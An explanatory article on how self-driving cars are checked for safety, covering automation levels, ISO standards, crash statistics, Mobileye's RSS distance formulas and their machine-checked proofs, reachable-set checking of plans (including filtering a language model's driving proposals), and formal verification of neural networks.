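# Safety verification of autonomous vehicles: formal proof, simulation and on-road testing

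## What must be checked in a self-driving car

A self-driving car is a car in which hardware and software do all of the driving, without human supervision, at least under stated conditions. Engineers call that hardware and software an automated driving system (ADS). Cars of this kind already carry paying passengers. Waymo, which began in 2009 as a Google project, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and later added San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). (IIHS is the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body that insurers fund.)

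Safety verification, in the broad sense, means finding out whether a self-driving car is safe enough for public roads. Developers use three main methods: formal proof, simulation and on-road testing. A proof shows that a rule or component cannot produce certain outcomes, but it applies to a mathematical model of the car. A simulation usually runs the car's own software, but the traffic and the rest of the world are modelled. On-road testing, in which developers drive real cars and count what goes wrong, tests the whole car, but only in the situations that happen to come up.

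### One braking decision

Suppose a car is travelling at 30 mph along a city street when a pedestrian steps off the kerb. The car's cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) record the scene many times a second. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) describes one possible design, a modular architecture, in which separate pieces of software each do part of the job. Perception software identifies objects and road structures from the sensor measurements, and here it must detect the pedestrian and estimate her position and speed. Localization software estimates where the car itself is. Most designs also predict, in a separate module or within another one, where the pedestrian will be over the next few seconds, given that she might carry on, stop or step back. Planning software then selects a manoeuvre,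 in this case braking in lane rather than swerving, and control software converts it into commands for the actuators, which physically work the brakes and the steering.

A delay at any stage lengthens the stopping distance. At 30 mph the car covers about 13.4 metres a second. If the whole chain takes half a second and the brakes then slow the car by 7 metres per second every second, a plausible figure for a dry road, the car stops after about 19.5 metres. If the perception software needs another half second to classify an object as a pedestrian rather than street furniture, the stopping distance rises to about 26 metres. Errors also pass from one stage to the next, so even flawless planning software can steer into a person who is missing from its list of objects.

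The stages call for different kinds of check. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, a paper from the driver-assistance supplier Mobileye, argue that developers can check sensing efficiently offline, by comparing the software's output with known right answers for large sets of recordings. Whether a pedestrian stood at the kerb does not depend much on what the car did next. Planning is harder to check this way because other road users react to the car, and a fixed recording cannot contain those reactions. For example, the pedestrian may freeze when the car brakes, and the driver behind may brake late.

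Some developers replace part or all of the modular chain with an end-to-end network, a neural network trained to map sensor data directly to driving decisions or commands. Such a network can use cues that no designer thought to put on the object list, but it is harder to check. In a modular car, an engineer can write a requirement that the object list include a pedestrian at 30 metres, then check whether it did. An end-to-end network need not produce such a list, so there may be no intermediate output between the camera image and the brake command for which to write a requirement. The tester must then rely mainly on the behaviour of the whole car. Many systems fall somewhere between the two designs.

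### Who is driving, and where

The engineering association SAE International publishes the usual scale of automation, from Level 0 (none) to Level 5 (full). Its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) assigns a level to whichever feature is switched on at the time, so one car can operate at different levels during a single trip. Automatic emergency braking does not count as driving automation, because it intervenes only for a moment.

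Levels 2, 3 and 4 matter most here, and they differ in who must respond to a pedestrian. At Level 2 the system both steers and controls speed, as in General Motors' Super Cruise and Ford's BlueCruise, but the driver must watch the road throughout and brake if the software does not. At Level 3 the system does all the driving in some circumstances, and a person must be ready to take over when it requests this. At Level 4 the system needs no such person within its limits, and anyone on board is a passenger. These descriptions follow the *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), in which the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, requires companies to report crashes. *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (ISO/SAE, 2021), a joint edition of the SAE text, gives as examples a Level 3 feature for heavy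 freeway traffic and a Level 4 feature for a city centre with a fixed boundary. Waymo's taxis are Level 4. IIHS describes Level 3 cars as very rare and says that Level 5 cars, which would drive anywhere in all conditions, do not yet exist.

The term ADS covers only Levels 3 to 5. Level 2 systems are excluded, and this difference changes what a safety check must examine. At Level 2, the check must cover the software and an attentive human together, and human attention tends to fade when there is little to do. At Level 4, the software cannot rely on a human driver. If it cannot continue a trip, it must bring the car to a minimal risk condition by itself, for instance by stopping at the side of the road.

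The operational design domain (ODD) of an ADS is the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which it is meant to drive. An ODD might consist of mapped streets inside one city, at up to 45 mph, without snow. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2022) also counts the state of the system itself, such as its computing and sensing capabilities, among these conditions. Under that definition, a car can leave its ODD on a familiar street because ice has covered a sensor. Safety claims about an ADS apply within its ODD, so a developer can make them easier to support by narrowing the ODD, but the ADS must then recognise when it is about to leave that domain.

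### Verification, validation and two ways to fail

A specification states precisely what a system must or must not do, so that someone can check the system against it. In the braking example, one line of the specification could be "Detect a standing adult at 40 metres in daylight". Verification is checking whether the system meets its specification, and validation is checking whether it is safe in use. A car can pass verification and fail validation if whoever wrote the line about standing adults forgot people in wheelchairs.

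ISO makes a similar division in ISO 21448, its standard for driving functions that depend on complex sensors and software. For known scenarios (a scenario is a described traffic situation that can serve as a test), developers verify sensing, planning and actuation separately, and then the integrated system. They evaluate unknown scenarios differently, because they cannot write tests for situations they have not thought of. For these, the developer sets an acceptance criterion, such as a maximum accident rate taken from traffic statistics, and a validation target to support it, such as a number of hours driven without hazardous behaviour.

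ISO also separates two sources of danger and gives each its own standard. ISO 26262, *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), covers malfunctions in electronics and software, whether caused by random hardware failures or by systematic faults such as programming errors. It sets four levels of required rigour, from A to D, with D the strictest. For example, a hardware fault could make the processor that computes the brake command output a wrong number. A standard defence is to run two processors in parallel and compare their outputs every cycle, so that a fault goes undetected only if both processors fail in exactly the same way.

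The other source of danger is a car in which nothing is broken. This is the subject of ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), known as SOTIF. In one of its examples, an emergency braking system mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes on a highway. The hardware works and the code runs as written, but the system's perception is inaccurate, and the circumstances of that sign trigger the error. ISO calls such circumstances a triggering condition. Pairing the processors would not help, because both would make the same mistake. The weakness can also lie in the specification. In another example, an adaptive cruise control keeps too close to the vehicle in front because its rule about following distance is incomplete.

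ISO 26262 assumes that a function would be safe if it worked as intended. That is a reasonable starting point for airbags, but it leaves out much of the problem for an ADS. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argued in 2017 that a car could meet every functional safety requirement and still "crash into everyone and everything" through bad decisions, and that no standard covered those decisions. ISO issued a first version of ISO 21448 in 2019 and extended it to all levels of driving automation in 2022. The 2022 edition offers guidance and a framework for arguing that a system is safe, but sets no universal pass mark. ISO notes that the issues the standard covers apply particularly to systems that use machine learning. A separate standard covers cyberattacks.

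### Why driving is only partly specified

One part of a driving specification looks easy. A collision is a physical event, and in its reporting order NHTSA defines a crash as an impact with another road user or with property that results, or allegedly results, in damage, injury or death. (Even this definition has a soft edge. It also covers a car that touches nothing but contributes to someone else's crash through its steering or braking, and deciding what contributed takes judgement.)

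No car on a public road can meet the specification "never be in a collision". Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that a car surrounded by others on a highway can do nothing to guarantee that none of them will hit it. The law also requires less than that of human drivers. Tort law, the law of compensation for harm, requires "reasonable care", which is not defined by a formula.

If a pedestrian steps out from between two parked vans 10 metres ahead, a car with the same half-second delay and brakes as before stops with more than 3 metres to spare at 15 mph. At 20 mph it needs about 10.2 metres and just reaches her. At 30 mph it hits her at roughly 26 mph. An ADS that slowed to 15 mph beside every row of parked vehicles would be safer for people who step out, but it would also hold up the whole street. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues warn that overly defensive driving confuses other drivers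 and blocks traffic. Most people would put reasonable care somewhere between the extremes, at a point that cannot be worked out from physics alone and that depends on the street, the hour and whether there is a school nearby.

Mobileye's proposal, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), is a set of formulas for safe distances and proper responses, and the company wants to settle the parameter values in discussion with regulators. ISO also leaves room for judgment, defining safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, and unreasonable risk as risk that people judge unacceptable "according to valid societal moral concepts". Engineers can check whether a car obeys a distance formula, but validation, and in part the public, must determine whether the formula fairly represents reasonable care.

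### How rare the events are

Even when a bad outcome is easy to recognize, it is hard to observe often enough to count. NHTSA's *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026) gives the latest full US figures: 36,297 fatal crashes, about 1.68 million injury crashes and 6.18 million police-reported crashes of every kind, over 3,294 billion vehicle miles. That is one fatal crash for every 91 million miles, one injury crash for every 2 million and one reported crash for every 530,000. A car driven 12,000 miles a year would take about 7,600 years to cover 91 million miles. Pedestrian deaths, the worst outcome in the braking example, are rarer still. Crashes killed 7,080 pedestrians in 2024, or one for every 465 million miles.

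Newer figures are available for deaths, but not yet for all crashes. The rate fell from 1.19 deaths per 100 million miles in 2024 to an estimated 1.10 in 2025, according to NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026). NHTSA's press release *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* (November 2026) gives an estimate of 1.02 for January to June 2026. The comparable figure is 1.05 for the first half of 2025, because rates tend to be lower in the first half of the year.

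These numbers give orders of magnitude and are not a pass mark. The estimated death rate for 2025 ranges from 0.47 per 100 million miles in Rhode Island to 1.59 in New Mexico, so a fleet's record means little unless it is compared with human driving in the same places. Police reports also miss around half of all crashes and a third of those with injuries, according to IIHS.

Deaths are too rare to serve as routine feedback, and no developer should want to learn from them, so companies also collect other kinds of evidence. Simulation can produce dangerous situations at will, but a simulated drive differs from the corresponding real one, a difference called the reality gap. Developers increasingly combine their evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The standard UL 4600 offers criteria for safety cases.

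| Kind of evidence | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Formal proof | Does a model of the car, or of one component, meet its specification for every input in a stated set? |
| Simulation | What does the software do in scenarios too rare or too dangerous to stage with real people? |
| Test track | Does the real car, with its own sensors and brakes, handle a scenario that testers chose and can repeat? |
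| Test miles on public roads | What goes wrong in traffic that nobody staged, while a human test driver can still step in? |
| Fleet records | How often do driverless cars in service crash, compared with human drivers on similar roads? |
| Case reports | Why did one particular crash happen, and why did earlier checks not prevent it? |

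## Mathematical proofs about driving decisions

Formal verification (proving that a model meets its specification) needs a specification that is precise and that a car can meet by its own actions, unlike "never be in a collision" or "take reasonable care". Mobileye's RSS formulas are an attempt to provide one for driving decisions. They require a car to keep certain distances and to respond in a fixed way when a distance becomes too short. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted such a specification because they thought no practical amount of test driving could prove a car safe enough. They also proved that there would be no collisions if every road user followed these rules.

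### The safe following distance

RSS expresses five common-sense rules mathematically. Drivers must not hit the car in front, and they must not cut in recklessly. The third rule is that "right of way is given, not taken", so a green light does not entitle anyone to drive into a car stuck in the junction. Drivers must also take care where their view is limited, and they must avoid a crash if they can do so without causing another.

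The rule about the car in front is the easiest to formalize. Picture a single lane in which nobody reverses. The follower must leave enough room to stop behind the leader in the worst case, and RSS says exactly what the worst case is. The leader brakes as hard as the model allows. The follower does not react for a whole response time, and even speeds up during it. Then it brakes, but only as hard as it has promised to. The smallest safe gap is

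d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / (2b) − w² / (2B)

or zero if the result is negative.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| v | Follower's speed | 20 m/s (45 mph) |
| w | Leader's speed | 20 m/s |
| ρ | Follower's response time | 0.5 s |
| a | Follower's greatest acceleration during the response time | 3 m/s² |
| b | Braking that the follower promises to reach at least | 4 m/s² |
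| B | Hardest braking expected of the leader | 8 m/s² |

Before it reacts, the follower covers 10 metres at its original speed and about 0.4 metres more by accelerating. It is then travelling at 21.5 m/s and needs another 57.8 metres to stop, for a total of 68.2 metres. The leader travels 25 metres before stopping, so the safe gap is the difference, about 43 metres.

### The proper response and the proof

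In RSS, a situation counts as dangerous as soon as the gap is smaller than d, even if a crash is not imminent. The follower must then carry out what Mobileye calls the proper response. During the response time, it may do anything except accelerate harder than a. After that, it must brake at b or more until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. If it has stopped and the gap is still too small, it must stay where it is. The only requirement for the leader is that it not brake harder than B.

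A following car that always obeys the rule will never hit the car ahead. The proof is by induction. It shows that safety at one moment carries over to a later moment, then repeats this step.

The argument begins when the follower first moves off, which it may do only with a safe gap. If the gap stays safe, there is no crash, because a gap has to become unsafe before it can become zero. If the gap stops being safe, it equals d at that moment, and the follower starts its proper response. The formula leaves enough room for this case, so the cars do not touch before the gap is safe again or the follower has stopped. A stopped follower waits until the gap is safe before moving off. Either way, the follower drives on only with a safe gap, as at the start, so the same reasoning covers the next stretch of the trip.

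The formula compares only the places where the two cars stop, so the proof must also rule out an earlier collision. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues do this by comparing speeds. If the leader is faster at first, the gap grows until the speeds are equal. The leader then becomes the slower car, because it brakes harder, and the gap shrinks until both have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or at the end. Hasuo (2022) points out in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* that this argument works only if B is larger than b. If the follower brakes harder than the leader, the gap can be smallest partway through, and the formula will miss it.

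Hasuo also explains why the result is useful to an engineer. RSS reduces the question of whether a car will be safe over the next ten seconds to an inequality between speeds and positions that the car can measure now.

### What the assumptions cost

The follower cannot know how good the leader's brakes are, so somebody has to choose a value for B. The table below varies B and keeps everything else in the example the same. The last column shows how many cars per hour one lane could carry if each were 5 metres long and kept the minimum gap.

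| Leader's hardest braking (B) | Safe gap | Time gap | Cars per lane per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 m/s² | 43 m | 2.2 s | About 1,500 |
| 10 m/s² | 48 m | 2.4 s | About 1,350 |
| Instant stop | 68 m | 3.4 s | About 980 |

Braking at 10 m/s² is plausible, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use that figure in another example. If the follower has left 43 metres on the assumption that the leader brakes at no more than 8 m/s², and the leader brakes at 10, the proof no longer applies. In the worst case the gap is 5 metres too short, and the follower hits the stationary leader at about 6 m/s, or 14 mph. A developer could rule this out by assuming that the leader may stop instantly, but every car would then have to leave enough room to stop as if the car in front were parked. Mobileye's researchers accept that this would not allow a normal flow of traffic. They note that even a gap of 1.5 seconds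 is more than many people leave on a highway.

The follower's own brakes matter even more. Raising its guaranteed braking from 4 to 6 m/s² cuts the safe gap from 43 metres to 24. A developer who wants a brisk ride therefore has a reason to guarantee strong braking, and the car has to achieve it even with worn tyres and on a wet road. RSS allows different values for rain, ice and snow, but the car must then recognise which surface it is on. Hasuo quotes values from research on how people follow other cars: a response time of 0.3 seconds, an acceleration of 2 m/s² and the same braking limits as in the example. These give a safe gap of about 34 metres at 20 m/s.

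None of these figures is mathematically wrong, and the proof can't be used to choose between them. The values determine what each driver may expect of the others, which is why Mobileye wants regulators to have a say in setting them. Standards bodies have addressed part of this, and Hasuo considers the work on IEEE 2846 the most notable effort to use RSS in a standard. The engineering association IEEE published that standard in 2022. It defines a minimum set of assumptions about the foreseeable behaviour of other road users, which developers must consider when they build safety models for an ADS. It does not make the RSS formulas compulsory.

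### Lane changes, junctions and people out of sight

Two cars driving side by side in separate lanes have no lengthwise gap between them, but nobody considers this dangerous. RSS therefore also defines a safe sideways distance, and a situation is dangerous only when both distances are too short. The proper response depends on which distance became too short last. If it was the sideways distance, a car that was drifting towards the other must stop drifting. If it was the lengthwise distance, a car that was catching up with another in the same lane must brake. So a driver who cuts in too closely has broken a duty, but the driver behind has not.

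Each car works out its duties towards every other road user separately and then obeys the strictest. This keeps the calculation short, but it works only because the duties never conflict. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe a reasonable-looking rule that would make them conflict. If a car also had to speed up a little when another approached fast from behind, it might have to accelerate for the car behind and brake for the car ahead at the same time.

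The paper applies the same method to pedestrians, with different numbers. It assumes that someone standing in a residential street has a response time of half a second and an acceleration of 2 m/s², so she could cover 50 centimetres before stopping. A car must be able to stop outside a circle of that radius around her.

RSS needs a further assumption about people and cars out of sight, because a car that allowed for a vehicle at any speed behind every corner could never pull out of a side road. It therefore lets a car assume that hidden road users move at reasonable speeds, with limits that depend on the place and on who has priority. In the paper, this also means that a car may assume a child hidden behind a parked vehicle will not suddenly come out.

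### A proof that a computer has checked

Proofs on paper can contain errors, and Hasuo expects more errors as traffic scenes become more complicated. In *Slow Down, Move Over*, Strauss and Mitsch (2023) rebuilt the single-lane part of RSS in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover that accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed logical rules.

The model is a hybrid system in which a controller chooses accelerations at discrete times and differential equations describe the cars' continuous motion in between. While the gap is safe, the model allows either car any acceleration within its limits, so a single proof covers every controller that respects those limits.

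The proof depends on an invariant, a statement that is true at the start and stays true after each round of control and motion. Here the invariant is that the follower is behind the leader and would still be behind it if the follower braked at b and the leader at B until both had stopped. The software could in principle have finished the remaining algebra alone, but that would have taken too long, so Strauss and Mitsch broke it into smaller steps by hand.

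Strauss and Mitsch proved that RSS prevents collisions when two cars drive in the same direction, or when they meet head-on in one lane and both must brake. They also proved that the formula gives the smallest distance that works. With any shorter gap, some permitted sequence of accelerations ends in a crash. Making RSS safely less cautious on a single lane therefore requires changing its assumptions or the required response, for example by allowing the follower to swerve as well as brake. Strauss and Mitsch left sideways movement for later work. Their argument does not carry over directly, because a car can reverse its sideways motion without stopping first.

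A proof about a model does not cover a program that departs from it. Strauss and Mitsch close part of this gap by translating a controller from the model into Python, with a proof that the translation adds no new behaviour if rounding errors are ignored. They also derive monitors from the model, which are small checks that compare successive measurements of the cars and raise an alarm if the model could not have produced them. In one simulated test, the following car had a faulty controller that accelerated for one time step too many, and the monitor raised the alarm while the proper response could still have prevented the crash. The motion model remains simple. It omits tyre friction, for instance, which would make the proof considerably harder.

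### Proving a small part of the car

Planning software often includes optimization and neural networks, and few people expect a proof that covers all of it. Hasuo describes the simplex architecture, which avoids the need for such a proof by using two controllers. An advanced controller, which can be arbitrarily complex, drives most of the time. A simple controller executes only the proper responses. A switch monitors the RSS inequality and transfers control to the simple controller just before the inequality fails. The proof then has to cover only the switch and the simple controller.

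*Formal Development of Safe Automated Driving using Differential Dynamic Logic* (Selvaraj, Ahrendt and Fabian, 2022) applies this idea to a feature that drives within one lane at up to 100 km/h. Selvaraj works at Zenseact, a driving-software company. The requirement is that the car must not exceed a given speed at or beyond a given point, such as a stop line or the back of a queue. In the model, the ordinary controller may request any acceleration within set bounds, so the proof holds however that controller chooses. A separate safety controller checks each request and replaces it when necessary.

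The team modelled five versions of the decision logic in KeYmaera X and found during the proofs that small differences between them produced dangerous edge cases. To complete the proofs, the team also had to write down every assumption that safety depended on. That list is a good starting point for defining an operational design domain, and may be as useful to a developer as the theorem.

### Checking each plan on the road

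An RSS proof covers a whole class of situations in advance, whereas online verification checks the plan that a car is about to carry out in current traffic and repeats the check in every planning cycle. Matthias Althoff of the Technical University of Munich and John Dolan set out a version for road vehicles in 2014. In 2020 Pek, Althoff and two colleagues published a paper in *Nature Machine Intelligence* on using the method to prevent self-driving cars from causing accidents. According to *SANDRA* (Lin, Illing and Althoff, 2025), the most widely used technique for online verification is to compute reachable sets. A reachable set contains all the positions and speeds that a vehicle or person could have at a later time, given stated limits on their motion.

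At the start of each cycle, the software predicts where every road user it has detected could be at each future moment. It narrows the possibilities using physics, since tyres can deliver only so much acceleration in any direction, and traffic law. For example, it may assume that drivers keep to their lanes, do not reverse and do not exceed the speed limit by more than 10 percent.

The planner then proposes a path with an intended part, which the car would follow until the next cycle, and a fail-safe part, which continues from there to a state in which the car could remain safely for as long as necessary, such as a standstill. The software checks whether the car's outline would overlap any of the predicted areas at any time along the whole path. If there is no overlap, the car drives the intended part and keeps the fail-safe part in reserve. Otherwise, it discards the new path and carries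 out the fail-safe manoeuvre from the previous cycle, which has already passed the check. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (Orzechowski, Meyer and Lauer, 2018) presents this as another induction, in which a car that starts in a safe state with a checked manoeuvre in reserve always has one.

The set of positions a car could reach grows quickly. A car travelling at 20 m/s that can accelerate or brake at up to 8 m/s² will have covered between 16 and 24 metres after one second, a stretch of 8 metres. After two seconds it will have covered between 24 and 56 metres, a stretch of 32 metres, and after three seconds the stretch is 71 metres long. If the speed limit is 20 m/s and the software assumes that no car exceeds 22 m/s, the stretch after two seconds shrinks to about 20 metres. However, a car driven faster than 22 m/s can then be outside the set.

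The fail-safe part has to be short because the predicted areas keep growing. In heavy traffic, they would soon cover the whole road, and no plan could pass.

Orzechowski and colleagues extended the method to road users that the car cannot see. Wherever the edge of the car's view crosses a lane from which someone could enter its path, their software places an imaginary vehicle. This vehicle could be anywhere along that edge, at any speed and heading within set ranges, and the car must avoid its reachable set as it would a visible vehicle's. The car must therefore approach a blind corner slowly enough to stop for anything that might come round it at the assumed speeds.

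### Filtering the decisions of a language model

Lin and colleagues' system, SANDRA, applies the check to a large language model, a planner whose internal workings nobody can verify. A program describes the scene in words, including lanes, speeds and nearby vehicles. The model outputs three proposals, ranked from best to worst, each combining a speed decision (such as "accelerate") with a lane decision. The software translates each proposal into a formula in temporal logic, a notation for statements such as "always stay in this lane" or "eventually stand still". It then computes the states that the car could reach while satisfying the formula and avoiding other road users. If no such state exists at some point within the planning horizon, it rejects the proposal. The car carries out the first proposal that passes, or a fail-safe manoeuvre if none does.

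In one example from a German city, the car was approaching a junction at 7.7 m/s and the user had asked it to drive faster. The first choice from OpenAI's GPT-4o was to accelerate into the right-hand lane. This failed the check because the vehicle ahead could fill all the remaining space, which left no safe states after 2.4 seconds. The second choice, changing lanes at a constant speed, also failed. The third, slowing down in the same lane, passed at first but failed when Lin and colleagues added three German traffic rules to the check. The car was already too close to the vehicle ahead to restore a safe distance without braking abruptly, and it had to make a fail-safe stop.

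They also tested SANDRA in a highway simulator, with 30 runs in each of three settings: light traffic on four lanes, dense traffic on four lanes, and dense traffic on five lanes. They compared it with DiLu, an earlier driving agent based on a language model. One version of SANDRA checked proposals only against the other cars' most likely movements, and another checked them against every movement within the limits.

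| Planner | Runs without a collision | Average distance in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| DiLu | 93%, 53%, 77% | 117 m, 95 m, 102 m |
| SANDRA, most likely movements | 83%, 73%, 83% | 114 m, 94 m, 99 m |
| SANDRA, most likely movements and traffic rules | 100%, 97%, 100% | 84 m, 68 m, 73 m |
| SANDRA, all movements | 100%, 100%, 100% | 114 m, 89 m, 86 m |
| SANDRA, all movements and traffic rules | 100%, 100%, 100% | 86 m, 70 m, 72 m |

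The second and fourth rows make the most telling comparison because they used the same language model and method of checking. The car crashed in about a fifth of the runs when the predictions were merely likely, and in none when they covered everything. Covering everything reduced the distance driven slightly in light traffic and more in dense traffic. Adding the traffic rules reduced it much further, and the car spent about a quarter of its time on fail-safe manoeuvres. Lin and colleagues attribute this mainly to the simulator, which usually started the car too close to the one ahead. In light traffic, the fully cautious version also braked abruptly without good reason more often than DiLu did, which is unpleasant for passengers and risky for whoever is behind.

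Ninety runs without a crash are little evidence of safety by themselves, especially since the simulated drivers followed a standard traffic model and kept within the assumed limits, and the software knew exactly where they were. The runs do show that the check can work alongside an unreliable planner without bringing the car to a halt. The check takes about 0.03 seconds on average. GPT-4o took 5.6 seconds to reply, in which time a car at 20 m/s covers 111 metres, and a much smaller model running locally took 0.7 seconds. Checking all twelve possible combinations took less time than asking either model. The language model thus contributes a preference among the options, but safety does not depend on it.

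Exact reachable sets are usually too hard to compute, so the software uses sets that are slightly too large. This errs on the side of caution for other road users, but it can make the car's own proposal look safer than it is. An empty set proves that a proposal is unsafe, but a non-empty set might contain only states the car could not reach. The planner still has to find an actual path within the set, and the fail-safe manoeuvre has to be ready in case it cannot.

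### Where the guarantee ends

All these proofs take the positions and speeds of other road users as given. The method of Orzechowski and colleagues accepts ranges instead of exact values, so developers can widen the ranges to allow for small measurement errors. Wider ranges do not help if the perception software misses a pedestrian entirely. The safety check then includes no reachable set or safe distance for her, so the car can pass the check and still hit her.

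Mobileye proposes using several sensing systems. Suppose that three of them, built on different sensors, each judge whether a situation is dangerous, and the majority decides. If each one is wrong with probability p, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues show that the majority is wrong with a probability of at most 6cp², where c measures how much more often two systems fail together than they would by chance. With p at one in 100,000 and c at 1, the limit is six in ten billion. If joint failures are a thousand times more common than chance would suggest, it rises to six in ten million. The limit therefore depends heavily on c, and the researchers support a low value by reasoning about sensors, without measurements. Fog affects both cameras and lidar, for example, but a camera tends to miss objects in fog while lidar tends to report objects that are not there. This reasoning is plausible for fog but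 less obviously true of a person in an unusual costume or a truck lying on its side, which could confuse several systems for the same reason.

Other road users can also break the assumptions, and some do brake harder than B, run red lights or drive at twice the speed limit. The defenders of RSS have never claimed otherwise, and Hasuo calls it unrealistic to expect a world without accidents. They reply that when somebody else fails to respond properly, RSS also requires a car to look for an evasive manoeuvre, by braking or steering, and to carry it out if it breaks no duty to anyone else. Lin and colleagues also fall back on a fail-safe manoeuvre if a prediction turns out to be wrong. Both measures are sensible, but they are best efforts. The evasive manoeuvre, for instance, relies on a guess that the other driver will carry on as before.

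Coverage is also a problem, as Hasuo notes, because each rule needs its own proof for its own kind of scene, and there are a huge number of kinds. He argues that a partial set of rules still protects a car in the scenes it covers if it works as a safety layer around an ordinary planner, and that a rule once proved stays proved. The mathematics does stay valid, but its assumptions may become outdated as brakes, vehicles and driving habits change.

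The most serious objection to RSS is that it guarantees only that a car will not be to blame, so people can still get hurt. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues discuss a pedestrian waiting at a red light beside a crossing. The car may drive past at normal speed, and if she steps out too late for it to stop, it is not responsible. The same applies to the child behind the parked car. Under RSS, there are even crashes for which nobody is responsible. For example, a driver swerves at the last moment round a stationary car, and the next car, which had kept a proper distance, hits the stationary one. The second driver was entitled to assume that the first would leave room to brake, and the first was not in the collision.

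Mobileye's researchers would say that human drivers rely on the same assumptions every day, and that traffic would stop if they did not. They also let the limits assumed for hidden road users vary by place, so a regulator could require more caution beside a school than on a main road. This is a fair answer, but it moves the ethical decision into the choice of parameters, which the proof does not address. Hasuo regards clear responsibility as a benefit in its own right, because manufacturers currently face liabilities that they cannot predict. It would help them and could bring driverless cars to the road sooner, but it does not by itself prevent injuries.

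Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2021), in *Algorithmic Ethics*, examined the duties themselves. They translated part of RSS into deontic logic, which deals with what an agent ought to do rather than what it will or can do, and showed that a car can satisfy the rules and still help cause an accident between others. They concluded that RSS needs refining. A developer could add a duty to cover this case, but would also need to measure harm to others, such as injuries per mile, to find out whether the longer list of duties makes anyone safer.

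## Mathematical proofs about neural networks that see and steer

The proofs about following distances and fail-safe manoeuvres start from a list of road users and their positions. In most self-driving cars a neural network produces that list from sensor data, and in an end-to-end design a network also chooses the steering and braking. Researchers can now prove statements about fairly large networks, but finding a statement that is both provable and relevant to a real street is much harder.

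Few people work on mathematical proofs about neural networks that see and steer. Azaiez, Anisi and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Formal Methods for Autonomous Robots*, surveyed 181 papers from 2007 to 2024 that applied formal methods to robots and autonomous vehicles. Only 31 of them dealt with a machine-learning component.

### Bounding the output of a trained network

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. Each unit, or neuron, multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights and adds up the results. In the networks that are easiest to verify, the neuron then passes on the total if it is positive and zero otherwise, a rule called a rectified linear unit (ReLU). Once training has set the weights, the network is a fixed formula, so one can ask what outputs it can produce from a given set of inputs.

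Here is a toy network with two neurons and one input, s, which runs from 0 to 1:

output = max(0, s − 0.2) + max(0, 0.6 − s)

Let s be the thickness of fog, and let the network's output be a steering error that must stay below 1.0. Running the network at s = 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on would show the error at those values but not between them.

An exact solver works through the cases. Below s = 0.2, only the second neuron is active, and the output is between 0.4 and 0.6. From 0.2 to 0.6, both are active, s cancels out, and the output is 0.4. Above 0.6, only the first is active, and the output rises to 0.8. The true range is therefore 0.4 to 0.8, and the network is safe. Two neurons give at most four cases, but 300 give about 10⁹⁰. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues made such problems manageable with Reluplex, a solver that delays splitting into cases as long as possible.

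They tried it on networks for ACAS Xu, a system that advises aircraft when to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has 300 neurons and five inputs. Some of the original runs took days and others never finished, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. At the 2026 competition, three programs settled all 186 statements about these networks within a limit of about two minutes per statement. They proved 139 and found counterexamples to the other 47.

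Most of this speed comes from bound propagation, which computes bounds instead of exact answers. The simplest version computes a lower and an upper bound for each neuron in turn. If the final bounds are too loose, the program splits the input range and bounds each piece separately, as in the lower two rows for the toy network.

| Fog thickness (s) | First neuron | Second neuron | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
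| 0 to 1 | 0 to 0.8 | 0 to 0.6 | 0 to 1.4 |
| 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.3 | 0.1 to 0.6 | 0.1 to 0.9 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 0.3 to 0.8 | 0 to 0.1 | 0.3 to 0.9 |

Without the split, the upper bound is 1.4 and the proof fails, although the network is safe. The calculation adds the two neurons' highest values, but the first neuron reaches its highest value at s = 1 and the second at s = 0. With a split at 0.5, the output lies between 0.1 and 0.9, which proves that it stays below 1.0. These bounds can be wider than the true range but never narrower, so a failed proof does not show that a network is dangerous.

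CROWN, a family of methods that dates from 2018, bounds each neuron's output between two sloping lines instead of two fixed limits. In the toy network, the upper lines are 0.8s and 0.6(1 − s). Because both contain s, their opposite effects partly cancel when they are added. The sum is 0.6 + 0.2s, which is at most 0.8, so CROWN finds the exact maximum without splitting. It does less well in deep networks, where each layer's lines are calculated from loose bounds on the layer before. The best programs therefore combine the lines with splitting. For images, they usually split on whether a neuron is active, because halving the range of each of the thousands of inputs would produce too many pieces to check.

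### The largest networks verified so far

Researchers have held the VNN-COMP contest every year since 2020. The largest network in 2026 was VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters (numbers set by training). The winning program, α,β-CROWN, proved all 18 statements about it. The table gives that program's results for VGG-16 and for four tasks closer to driving.

| Network | Statement to prove | Result |
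|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | The label survives small changes to one or more pixels | 18 of 18 proved |
| Reduced version of the object detector YOLOv2 | At least one box still finds the object after small pixel changes | 66 of 72 proved, 6 undecided |
| Three classifiers of traffic signs | The label survives small pixel changes | None of 45 proved, 36 disproved, 9 undecided |
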